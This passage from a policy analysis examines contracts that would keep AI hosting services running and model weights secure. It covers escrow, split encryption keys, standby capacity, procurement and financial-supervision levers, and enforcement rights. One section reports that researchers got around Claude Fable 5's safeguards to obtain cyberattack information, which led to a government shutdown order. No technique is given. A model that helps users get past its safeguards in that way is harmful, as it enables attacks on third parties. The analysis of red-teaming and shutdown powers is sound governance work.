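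The contract should tie the right to step in to an early, measurable failure, such as four hours of downtime or less than three months' cash, so that the coordinator can act before the host files for bankruptcy. ICANN's power to appoint an emergency operator likewise depends on measured failures. But a host can file within hours, and the bankruptcy stay may then freeze a half-finished takeover.

Essential assets are safer if the host doesn't own or control them. The developer should own the weights and control the encryption keys, and an independent bank should hold any emergency fund. The coordinator, the host and the lenders could also agree on a draft transition order for the court to consider on the first day of the case. The judge wouldn't have to approve it, but would probably welcome a plan that the main creditors already supported.

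Other countries have their own insolvency rules, so an international host may need to go to courts in several countries at once. When Cyxtera filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey, its Canadian bank accounts were put on hold. Its lawyers said it needed a Canadian court to recognise one of the American orders before the accounts could work normally again.

### Depositing the weights

Software customers have long used escrow for source code, and a developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way. The escrow agent would release them if, for example, the service had been down for a week and nobody could restore it.

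Escrow adds little when an outside host fails, because the developer normally has its own copy of the model. It is more useful if the developer itself collapses, or if the developer hosts its own model and loses both the data centre and the people who ran it. In those cases the airline needs someone else who can run the model.

The weights alone wouldn't be enough because, as with Kimi K2, an operator can have the right weights and still provide a much worse service. The deposit should also include the serving software, the settings and a private set of test questions. After each major update, the agent should load the model on rented machines and check that it passes the test.

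The new operator also needs a licence to run the model, and the developer should sign it before any trouble arises. American bankruptcy law often lets a licensee keep using intellectual property after a bankrupt owner rejects the contract, as long as the licensee keeps paying. It's less clear that a promise of a future licence would survive rejection.

Each deposit is another copy for thieves to target. Encryption helps, but then someone has to keep the key. A standard cryptographic method can divide a key among three holders, such as the developer, the coordinator and the escrow agent, so that any two of them can rebuild it and one alone learns nothing. Suppose each holder has an independent 1 percent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, and a 1 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency:

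| Holders needed to rebuild the key | Chance that thieves can rebuild it | Chance that nobody can rebuild it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Requiring two of the three holders is a good compromise. With a single holder, both risks would be 1 percent. The real risks would be higher than those in the table if all three holders used the same cloud or the same security software.

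For a model that criminals could use to do great harm, even an encrypted deposit may not be worth the risk. Its owner could instead keep the spare copies in its own secure facilities and promise customers an older, safer model as the backup.

### Finding machines to run them

A copy of the weights is useless without machines that can run it. Storing a few terabytes costs very little, but renting enough GPUs to serve a popular model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so most of the cost of continuity is spare capacity.

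Splitting the work among more hosts reduces that cost. If *n* hosts share the work equally and the service must survive the loss of any one, the spare capacity has to equal 1 ÷ (*n* − 1) of the normal load. The chance of theft rises at the same time. If each host has an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing the weights:

| Hosts | Spare capacity, as a share of normal load | Yearly chance of theft |
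|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |

A developer can use the spare machines for research and pause that work in an emergency. Most of Anthropic's computing already goes to research and development, according to Tom's Hardware, so a large developer may have a substantial reserve without buying more machines. The machines would need the serving software and enough network capacity for customers' traffic, and the developer should rehearse the switch from research to serving customers at least once a year.

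Smaller developers could pay a standby host to reserve machines. The contract should identify machines that already exist and have power, because a reservation in an unfinished building wouldn't help if a fire shut down the main host's site before the building was ready. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) warns that a data centre customer is often buying a future service, which depends on construction, permits and electricity.

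Several developers might also share a reserve of machines. This works well if there is a fire at one site, but badly if a war or a faulty chip affects many hosts at once, because all the developers will want the same machines. The contract should settle in advance who gets them. For instance, a hospital's service might come before an image generator.

### Paying for the exit and taking over

A host could set aside money in advance for an orderly closure. UKCloud's peak funding need of £20 million equalled about six months of its 2020 revenue, even with much higher prices for customers. Cyxtera's $150 million of new money equalled about three months of its receipts. Two cases are too few to set a rule, but they suggest that a fund covering only a few weeks would be too small.

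That is a lot of money for a fast-growing host to set aside. A letter of credit would tie up less cash, though the bank would charge a fee and want collateral. It would also generally be safer if the host went bankrupt than money in the host's own account, because the bank pays from its own funds.

Hosts could instead contribute to a common fund. If ten similar hosts each needed $100 million but no more than one was likely to fail at a time, they could contribute $10 million each. The fund would be far too small if demand for AI fell sharply and several failed together. Careful hosts would also object to subsidising reckless ones, so riskier hosts should pay more.

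A step-in right is much more useful if it comes with funding. The receiver and managers who ran UKCloud did something close to stepping in, and they relied on public funds and on keeping the staff. ICANN's standby operators can move a registry's small database to their own servers, but nobody can do that with a hall full of GPUs, so an emergency AI operator would usually have to run the machines where they are. It would need access to the building and management systems, agreements with the landlord and the power company, and permission to hire the existing engineers.

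A replacement operator could also gain access to the model weights. The contract should name this operator in advance, because a few days is too little time to vet a new company properly, and should require it to meet the host's own security level. If no such operator is available, it may be safer to shut the site down and send the traffic elsewhere.

The coordinator needs some warning too. UKCloud's funding problem was public for over a year, and the government had a team watching important suppliers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022-23* (2023). Many AI hosts are private companies, so a contract should require monthly figures for cash, upcoming debt payments and missed bills.

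### When the host wants to leave

A host that withdraws for commercial reasons can usually afford to keep serving for a while, so the customer mainly needs time and cooperation. The 90-day exit in SpaceX's deals with Anthropic may not provide enough of either.

The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and help customers move to a competitor or to their own systems. Under the Act as passed in 2023, a contract can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The move should then normally take no more than 30 days, during which the provider must keep the service running. If that isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to explain why. Customers then get at least another 30 days to retrieve their data. The Act also bans switching charges from January 2027.

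These rules make it easier to leave a host before it fails, and to keep a tested alternative. They are less useful in an emergency. The customer has to start the process, so the Act doesn't require a host that wants to withdraw to stay for a year. The Act also provides no money, and a bankrupt host may have no engineers left to help.

The Act also doesn't give an airline the model. An airline that buys Claude through a cloud can take its own data and instructions to a new host, but not the weights, which are Anthropic's trade secret. A developer that runs its own model on bare metal can take the weights too. Koon notes that exporting data from a proprietary AI service may not preserve what the model did.

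### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version, with extra safeguards, of its more powerful Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's hosts, got around the safeguards and obtained information about carrying out a cyberattack.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

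No continuity clause could have kept Fable 5 running despite the government order. A court won't normally make a company break the law to honour a contract, and hosting contracts usually excuse a provider that obeys a government order. A second host didn't help either, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

Customers who bought access through the large cloud providers waited slightly longer than those who used Anthropic's own platforms. The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return to the company's own platforms on 1 July. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft followed soon after, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

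The best protection was having another model to switch to. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so an airline that had tested its chatbot on Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched to it the same evening. A 90-minute deadline leaves no time to start testing and little time to call in staff, so the switch should be automatic.

Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Some requests now went to Opus 4.8, and users complained that ordinary coding had become worse. Customers should therefore rerun their own tests before returning to a restored model.

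The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes treating access to a model as an export as novel, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export rules "a strained fit". But Anthropic obeyed immediately and argued afterwards, and a host with 90 minutes to comply would almost certainly have to do the same. The contract can at least require the host to tell its customers what the order covers, protect the weights while the service is off, and help the developer challenge the order.

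### Keeping the power to stop

Anthropic thought this order was a mistake, arguing that the flaws found were minor and that other public models could find them too. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. If a model is helping criminals attack hospitals, someone has to be able to switch it off quickly.

Most measures that keep a service running also make it harder to shut down a dangerous model. A model with five hosts, an escrow deposit and a standby operator has at least seven places where someone must obey a shutdown order. A system set up to restart a failed service automatically might bring a dangerous model back online.

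A continuity contract should therefore include some duties about stopping:

- The developer keeps a current list of every copy of the weights and who can run it.
- Standby hosts and emergency operators accept the same stop orders as the main host.
- Automatic restarts are disabled after a deliberate shutdown.
- Each host rehearses closing the service safely, including how to warn customers and hand urgent work to people or another model.

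The power to stop a service can also be abused. A government might use it to punish a company it dislikes, and a criminal with control of it could demand ransom from thousands of businesses. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June order exposed enormous government power over frontier AI with no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). He also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

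A contract can't limit what a government may lawfully order, but it can limit a coordinator's power to stop a model. The coordinator might be allowed to stop a model for 72 hours if it has specific evidence of serious danger. After that, the service would resume unless an independent panel agreed to extend the stop. Three days would give experts time to examine a claim like the one about Fable 5, and most businesses could get by on a backup for that long.

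The ability to stop only part of a service would help even more. The June order covered foreign nationals, but it led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. A host that can block one customer, one country or one kind of request can deal with many dangers while keeping everyone else online. But checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would be intrusive, and probably not worth it just to prepare for another such order.

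Divided encryption keys involve the same trade-off. If any two of three holders can unlock the weights, the service can continue when one of them disappears, but a single holder who thinks the model is dangerous can't keep it off. If all three must agree, any one of them can prevent a restart, either by refusing, with or without good reason, or by losing its part of the key. Withholding a key only stops machines from starting. Those already running have the weights in memory, so someone must still be able to turn them off.

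## Who could make hosting providers sign?

A host with satisfied customers has little reason to sign a second contract with a coordinator. Tested backups, outside inspections and stop orders would cost it money, and much of the benefit would go to other people. Registries sign with ICANN because it controls the root zone. Nobody has that kind of hold over AI hosts, but several parties control something that some hosts want:

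| Who | What a host wants from them | Hosts they fail to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Permission to run a closed model | Hosts of open-weight models, and developers that host themselves |
| Governments as buyers | Public contracts | Hosts that don't sell to the government |
| Governments as landlords | Sites for data centres | Hosts on private land |
| Export licensors | Advanced chips for use abroad | Hosts in the country that makes the rules, and hosts with other chips |
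| Financial supervisors | Banks as customers | Hosts with few financial customers |
| Insurers and lenders | Insurance and credit | Hosts rich enough to do without them |

Any of these parties could refuse to deal with a host until it signed with a coordinator. None is known to have done so, but they have attached conditions of their own, some of which are close to what a coordinator would want.

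### Developers, and the example of card payments

The developer of a closed model has the simplest way to make a host sign, because the host can't run the model without the developer's permission. OpenAI got CoreWeave to accept demanding terms. But each developer bargains for itself, and one that is short of computing power may have to accept what the host offers, as Anthropic's 90-day arrangement with SpaceX suggests.

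The card payment industry shows how a few companies can impose a common standard. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain a security standard called PCI DSS. The card networks require the banks that process payments to make shops follow it, and a shop that refuses can't take cards. If a shop stores card numbers carelessly, a network can fine the bank, which can usually pass the fine on to the shop.

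Mitch and colleagues conclude from their case studies that industry-led schemes depend on powers that come from government. They cite PCI DSS and NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid. They are right about NERC, whose fines rest on a federal statute. But the card networks enforce PCI DSS mainly through contracts, so a private scheme can work without a statute if its members control something everyone needs.

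The leading developers could set up a similar body, as long as they kept prices and capacity out of it for antitrust reasons. A host that failed an inspection would then risk losing several models at once.

A developer's threat to leave its host would be much less credible than Visa's threat to drop a shop. Visa can easily do without one shop, but Amazon is Anthropic's host, investor and distributor, so Anthropic would struggle to leave. Developers would also choose which duties the contracts impose. They would probably insist that hosts protect model weights, since they lose money if a model is stolen. They have less reason to insist that a host warn a rival developer, or keep an airline's chatbot running after the developer has failed.

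### The Pentagon as a customer

Congress has told the Pentagon to use its buying power to make AI hosts more secure. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the yearly defence law, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI the department acquires and to make the contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, supply chain risks, tampering and theft. Its strictest level must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

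The law covers the weights of any model the department acquires. This could matter well beyond the military, because anyone who steals the commercial copy of a model also gets the weights the Pentagon uses. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can currently sell to federal agencies through an approved cloud without applying the full set of security controls to their own development systems. Section 1513 seems broad enough to close that gap.

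However, Section 1513 applies only to companies that contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI sold the Pentagon a model and ran it on a specialist cloud provider's machines, the provider would be only OpenAI's supplier, and the rules would need a flow-down clause to bind it. Section 1513 also doesn't require companies to keep a service running.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for one and asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026. That update doesn't appear to be public either.

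The Pentagon has paused part of the programme that the framework is supposed to extend. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. Many of them would have needed an outside assessment from November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that step on 13 July, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The underlying security rules still apply, though contractors mostly assess themselves.

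The Pentagon argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work (MeriTalk, *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, 2026). A task force had outlined reforms by late October (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The suspension of Phase 2 was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified to Congress. The head of a five-person company said it would have to spend just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

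A $200,000 outside assessment costs a five-person machine shop $40,000 per employee, which is a serious burden. A host with a billion-dollar contract could easily afford that, and even a much more thorough inspection. The Pentagon could therefore require outside assessments of frontier AI hosts while exempting small machine shops.

A Senate bill, S. 5601, would partly do this. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to describe how they protect model weights, confirm the information every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in defence AI contracts that have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The bill was with the Armed Services Committee in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*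 (2026).

### Enforcement without a break-in

The US government has an unusually strong way to enforce security terms in its contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly claims payment while hiding an important breach of those terms can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged, among other things, that they had stored defence documents with a cloud provider for about 20 months without making sure the provider met the required federal standard. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations didn't identify any cyberattack or data breach.

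A private coordinator would struggle to recover anything in such a case, because it couldn't show a loss. The government's claim was against the customers, but it also gives other customers a good reason to ask their hosts for proof of security. A host that couldn't provide it would lose their business.

### A clause that already flows down

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has moved faster than the Pentagon. Its new clause for large language models applies to solicitations issued since 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes terms that cover parts of all three duties:

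- A contractor must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours and then send daily updates until it is resolved.
- It must give 30 days' written notice before a major change, such as replacing the model.
- At the end of the contract, it must help move the government's data to another service and delete its own copies.

Contractors must pass certain requirements down to subcontractors that handle government data, and those subcontractors can include hosting providers. Contractors remain responsible for meeting the clause even when another company controls the model. The clause is much closer to a coordinator's standard contract than anything the Pentagon has published.

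Its protections are still fairly weak. Thirty days is half the notice that Anthropic already promises the public before retiring a model. If the developer retires a model, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. The incident rule concerns government data, so stealing a model's weights without touching that data might not trigger a report.

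GSA's June draft would have applied whenever a language model processed government data, even if the contractor used the model only incidentally. After industry complained, GSA narrowed the final clause to purchases in which the model is a material feature, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from the normal purchasing rules, and the formal rulemaking is separate.

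### Data centres on federal land

A government can also attach conditions to leases of its land. In January 2025 President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which told the defence and energy departments to each look for at least three sites for frontier AI data centres. The leases would have required companies at those sites to follow federal standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, and the protection would have covered any model weights used or stored there.

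The order went further than most contracts. It would have required companies to report who was investing in the data centre and the models, and to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to test those models for national security risks. The Pentagon was to issue security regulations for its sites within a year, with penalties.

President Trump revoked the order after about six months through *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized the order's diversity and climate requirements, but the revocation also removed its security terms.

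The government is still offering land at sites the Department of Energy chose in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The law firm Perkins Coie lists solicitations for all four, with deadlines between November 2025 and January 2026. The new order doesn't require the leases to include protections for model weights, but the department could add them.

Landowners have good leverage over a host while it is choosing a site, but most hosts can build elsewhere. A private landlord such as Applied Digital mainly wants its rent and has little reason to turn away a tenant over the security of someone else's model.

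### What happens when the buyer changes its mind?

The fate of the land order illustrates a general objection to making policy through procurement and leases. Such policy binds only companies that want the deal, and it changes when the government changes. Mitch and colleagues make the first point about federal purchasing, and add that terms that are too strict may drive suppliers away.

Federal contracts are a small part of a frontier developer's business. In 2025, four frontier developers each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA. That maximum is about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Anthropic has given up federal business over a term it disliked. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology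 after the company and the Pentagon disagreed about military uses of Claude. Excluding a supplier may punish it, but the government also loses the contract through which it could have protected the supplier's models.

Buyers also have other priorities. In October the Pentagon issued contract language on "unbiased AI", which gives a supplier 15 business days to respond to a notice about a model's outputs, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Another administration might replace that language with its own, so a host can't plan a ten-year building around terms that may last only four years.

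Defenders of procurement reply that a large buyer can change the whole market. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* compares the government to the big email providers, which required senders to adopt certain technical standards. Companies complied because they wanted to reach those providers' users. The author, Justin Philip Flores, has written a proposed AI standard and so has an interest in the argument. But Crowell & Moring also expects Section 1513 may help set standards outside defence. Running one secure system often costs a host less than keeping a separate one for the government.

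There is some evidence that requirements outlast the rule behind them. In a summer 2026 survey of defence contractors, 78 percent were still working towards certification or already had it, and only 23 percent of the main contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). The survey came from Redspin, which carries out certification assessments, and contractors that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. Many contractors had also already spent the money on certification. The results suggest that a pause of a few months does limited damage, but they are weak evidence of what a permanent repeal would do.

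Signed contracts give these terms only limited protection, because the customer can later ask to remove them and the supplier will usually be happy to agree. When the Pentagon suspended its outside assessments, it also told its officials to remove them from existing contracts.

A coordinator could make a government purchasing requirement more durable. Suppose the government bought AI only from hosts that had signed a five-year contract with an independent coordinator. A later administration could drop the requirement, but it couldn't release the hosts that had already signed. Hosts would therefore ask for a higher price, or for a right to leave if the government dropped the requirement. The coordinator should resist that right, because it would make the hosts' commitments depend once more on each administration keeping the requirement.

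### Export licences and G42

A host outside the United States may need an American licence to get the best chips, which gives the US government strong leverage over the host. The licence can also support a private contract.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials had worried about G42's links with China. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security and responsible use of AI, which they had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

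In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had American licences to send the United Arab Emirates the equivalent of another 60,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how well it protects model weights.

This arrangement comes closest to a coordinator's contract with an AI host, because a government applies the pressure and the host makes its promise to a private party. But Microsoft is poorly placed to enforce that promise. It owns part of G42, its president joined G42's board, and it wants to sell cloud services in the region, so a large penalty would hurt its own investment. An independent coordinator wouldn't have this conflict of interest.

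Export licences don't apply to a host in Texas that buys its chips from an American supplier, or to hosts that use Chinese chips. Licences give the government that issues them the most leverage before the chips arrive, though a host that wants to expand or replace its machines will need more licences later.

### Rules that make banks demand better terms

Financial supervisors can influence a hosting provider's contracts through its customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers.

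Every such contract has to cover service levels, help after an incident, and the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the customer inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier has to test its emergency plans, take part in the customer's simulated attacks where the law requires them, and keep providing the service for a transition period when the contract ends.

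If an airline asks a large cloud provider for an audit right, the provider can refuse or offer the airline a discount to drop the request. A European bank can't lawfully accept that discount, and the provider knows that every other European bank needs the same term. The law therefore gives a small bank some of the bargaining power of a large one.

DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee the most important suppliers. In November 2025 the supervisors published their first list of these suppliers, which has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or CoreWeave.

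Supervisors can demand information from a listed company, inspect it and recommend changes. If it won't cooperate with the inspection, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, that is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. Supervisors can't fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but they can publicize the refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

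Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", and its rules took effect in January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and a parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury hadn't yet designated any. A designated supplier would owe duties directly to the regulators, including testing its response to severe disruption and reporting serious incidents. The regulators could ultimately restrict the services it provides to financial companies.

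These regimes are strongest on stability and continuity, where developers have the least leverage. If a bank's audit makes a host test its backup generators, an airline that uses the same building benefits too. The regimes are less useful against the theft of model weights, because a financial supervisor wants payments to keep working, and a stolen model may cause enormous harm without interrupting payments. DORA also has limited reach over a specialist GPU cloud that serves a developer and has no banks as customers. It can reach such a host only through the subcontracting terms of companies above it in the supply chain.

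### Insurers and lenders

An insurer can refuse to cover a careless host or charge it more. FM, a large insurer of commercial property, publishes standards for preventing fires and other losses in data centres, and sends engineers to inspect the sites it insures. This works well for fire because the insurer pays for the damage and has seen many fires.

Model theft is much harder to insure. Cyber insurance commonly excludes the lost value of stolen trade secrets, which would include a model's weights. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers are avoiding losses that could bankrupt them, but this leaves them little reason to press hosts to defend against the most capable attackers.

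Insurance discounts may be too small to persuade a host to improve its security. Suppose a host pays $10 million a year for insurance and could get 20 percent off by making security improvements that cost $50 million a year. It would save $2 million on insurance, for a net loss of $48 million a year. To change the host's decision, the insurer would have to refuse coverage without the improvements, and the host would have to need that coverage.

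A bank that finances a hosting provider's chips usually requires the provider to insure them, and it could also require the provider to sign with a coordinator. CoreWeave's banks already have a say over important changes to its customer contracts, so this would extend their role only modestly. Lenders would care most about continuity, so they might oppose a coordinator's right to shut a model down.

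A host such as Google can pay for much of its equipment from its own income, or sell bonds that come with few conditions. Lenders therefore have the most power over specialist GPU clouds, the hosts most likely to run out of money.

### RAND's four models

These levers still need an organisation to set the standard, check compliance and punish failure. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to do this. They designed them for developers, but most of the features would also work for hosts:

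| Model | Why companies would comply | Strongest sanction | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law requires it | Suspended operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | They want federal customers | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | They want a good reputation | Loss of the certificate, and public disclosure | Medium to low |
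| Self-regulation with government help | They see a commercial benefit | None | Low |

The government-enforced model would divide developers into three levels by the amount of computation used to train their models. Developers at the top level, which would start at 10²⁶ operations, would face regular audits, government break-in tests and a duty to guard against foreign states. A host may have trained no models itself, so training computation is a poor measure for hosts. Giving each host the level of the most dangerous model it stores would make more sense.

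A company with a critical security failure would typically get 30 days to fix it, which is a long time to leave valuable weights exposed. The proposed fines would then start at $10 million and rise by, say, $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A host with $20 billion in revenue would reach its cap after 78 days, and most boards would take a $400 million fine seriously.

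The model would need an act of Congress, which the current administration seems unlikely to support. Its June 2026 order on AI explicitly ruled out licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Authorisation for federal use would be quicker. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and many large hosts already know that process. Outside assessors would test a company, and its approval would last for a fixed period, such as two years. The proposal ties the authorisation levels to RAND's five security levels, with SL5 for models that handle secret data.

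Under industry certification, a consortium would write the rules, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Companies might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them, and their engineers know which precautions work. But Mitch and colleagues think reputation is a weak incentive, so they expect the standards to be lenient. The card networks avoided this by making compliance a condition of accepting card payments. A hosting consortium would be much stronger if developers, banks or government buyers dealt only with its members.

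Under the fourth model, companies would choose their own precautions, and the government would help with standards, intelligence about attackers, vetting of staff and break-in tests by its own experts. This could be very useful to a host that wants to improve, but it does little to make an unwilling host do so.

### Offering protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes a different reward. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

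Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and that nobody yet knows which approach works best. Competing private bodies could try different standards and ways of checking them. They would oversee each company as a whole, because models change too often to be a good basis for regulation. Overseeing the whole company suits hosts well, since a host's staff, buildings and management systems protect every model it runs.

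Protection from misuse claims is worth less to hosts than to developers. If certification cost $20 million a year and removed most of the risk of such claims, a developer that expected $100 million a year in claims would join, but a host that expected $1 million wouldn't. To attract hosts, the law would have to protect them from claims they fear more, such as lawsuits after a model is stolen. Victims would then lose a possible source of compensation, so the protection should apply only if the host was actually meeting the standard at the time of the theft.

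Competition between certifiers creates another risk, because a host may choose the least strict one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, and government oversight should help. But the government would still need to test some certified hosts itself to find out which certifiers were too lenient.

Ball also points out that companies may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so a third party between them is useful. If there are several certifiers, they need to share incident reports with each other to preserve that benefit. Otherwise, a host that signed with one certifier might never hear about a flaw that another found in the same equipment.

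## What enforcement rights could a coordinator hold, and when would they work?

Suppose a host signs a coordinator's contract and then stops maintaining its backup generators. The coordinator might ask for the maintenance records, inspect the site, fine the host or end the contract. These responses need very different amounts of evidence, and some could hurt the airline and its travellers more than the host.

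The table lists nine rights, roughly from mildest to strongest. The terms are only illustrations, though ICANN's contracts contain versions of most of them.

| Right | Trigger | Proof needed | Speed | Harm to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A fixed date, or a reasonable question | None | Days | None |
| Audit | A yearly schedule, or signs of a fault | A stated reason for any extra audit | Same day if unannounced | Very little, if the testers are careful |
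| Published breach notice | A confirmed breach, once the host has repaired any security flaw | A test result that the host has had a chance to answer | Weeks | Little |
| Cure order | A confirmed breach | The same | Hours for an urgent flaw, otherwise about 30 days | Perhaps some downtime for repairs |
| Financial penalty | A deliberate breach, or one the host hasn't cured | An arbitrator's finding | Months | Indirect, if the host raises prices |
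| Posted bond | An unpaid penalty, or a listed failure | Documents that a bank can check | Days | Little |
| Ban on new business | Repeated or uncured serious breaches | A finding by an independent panel | Weeks | Existing users keep their service, but new customers have less choice |
| Step-in | A measured outage or cash shortage | The measurement | Hours | Small if a replacement is ready, otherwise large |
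| Termination | Wilful or repeated serious breaches | An arbitrator's finding | Months | Potentially severe |

A coordinator can use its information and audit rights constantly, and they produce the evidence it needs to use the rights further down the table. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about controlling frontier AI developers, notes that bank supervisors use their weaker powers about a thousand times for each use of the strongest. But a warning has little force if the host knows that an order will never follow.

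Some severe remedies must take effect quickly. An emergency operator has to take over within hours, so the trigger should be a number that nobody can reasonably dispute. A fine can wait for an arbitrator because it is worth the same after six months.

Terminating a host's contract is a weak penalty unless developers, banks or government buyers refuse to deal with hosts that haven't signed. A registry that loses its ICANN contract loses its domain ending, but a host would keep its buildings, chips and customers. It would also no longer have to obey the coordinator, so the duties to report past incidents and help customers move should continue after the contract ends.

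### When does a penalty deter?

A host that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it would save:

chance of detection × penalty > saving from the breach

Suppose a host could save $20 million a year by cutting security staff it had promised to keep, and the coordinator has a 25 percent chance of noticing. To deter the cut, the penalty has to be more than $20 million ÷ 0.25, or $80 million. If the contract caps the host's liability at $50 million, the host expects to pay only $12.5 million, so it still expects to gain $7.5 million by making the cut.

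Raising the cap would fix this, but so would better detection. If each audit has an independent 25 percent chance of finding the breach, the numbers change quickly:

| Audits a year | Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Expected payment under a $50 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $80 million | $12.5 million |
| 2 | 44% | $46 million | $21.9 million |
| 3 | 58% | $35 million | $28.9 million |

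A second audit is just enough to make the breach unprofitable and is probably much easier to negotiate than another $30 million of liability. The audits won't be fully independent, since a host that fooled one auditor may fool the next in the same way. The coordinator should therefore use different auditors and vary what they look at.

Losses outside the cap can also deter a breach. If a published breach notice would cost the host $40 million in lost profits, its total loss on being caught would be $90 million, and the breach would no longer be profitable. Those lost profits depend on customers being able to leave, which many developers can't easily do while computing power is scarce.

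The host must also be able to pay. A penalty of $80 million means little to a company with $10 million in the bank, and a fast-growing host may already have pledged most of its assets to lenders. A posted bond solves this problem. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI developers, cloud providers and others file with a public authority their plans for handling specified emergencies. They would also post bonds or buy insurance, which they would forfeit if they failed to follow those plans in an emergency.

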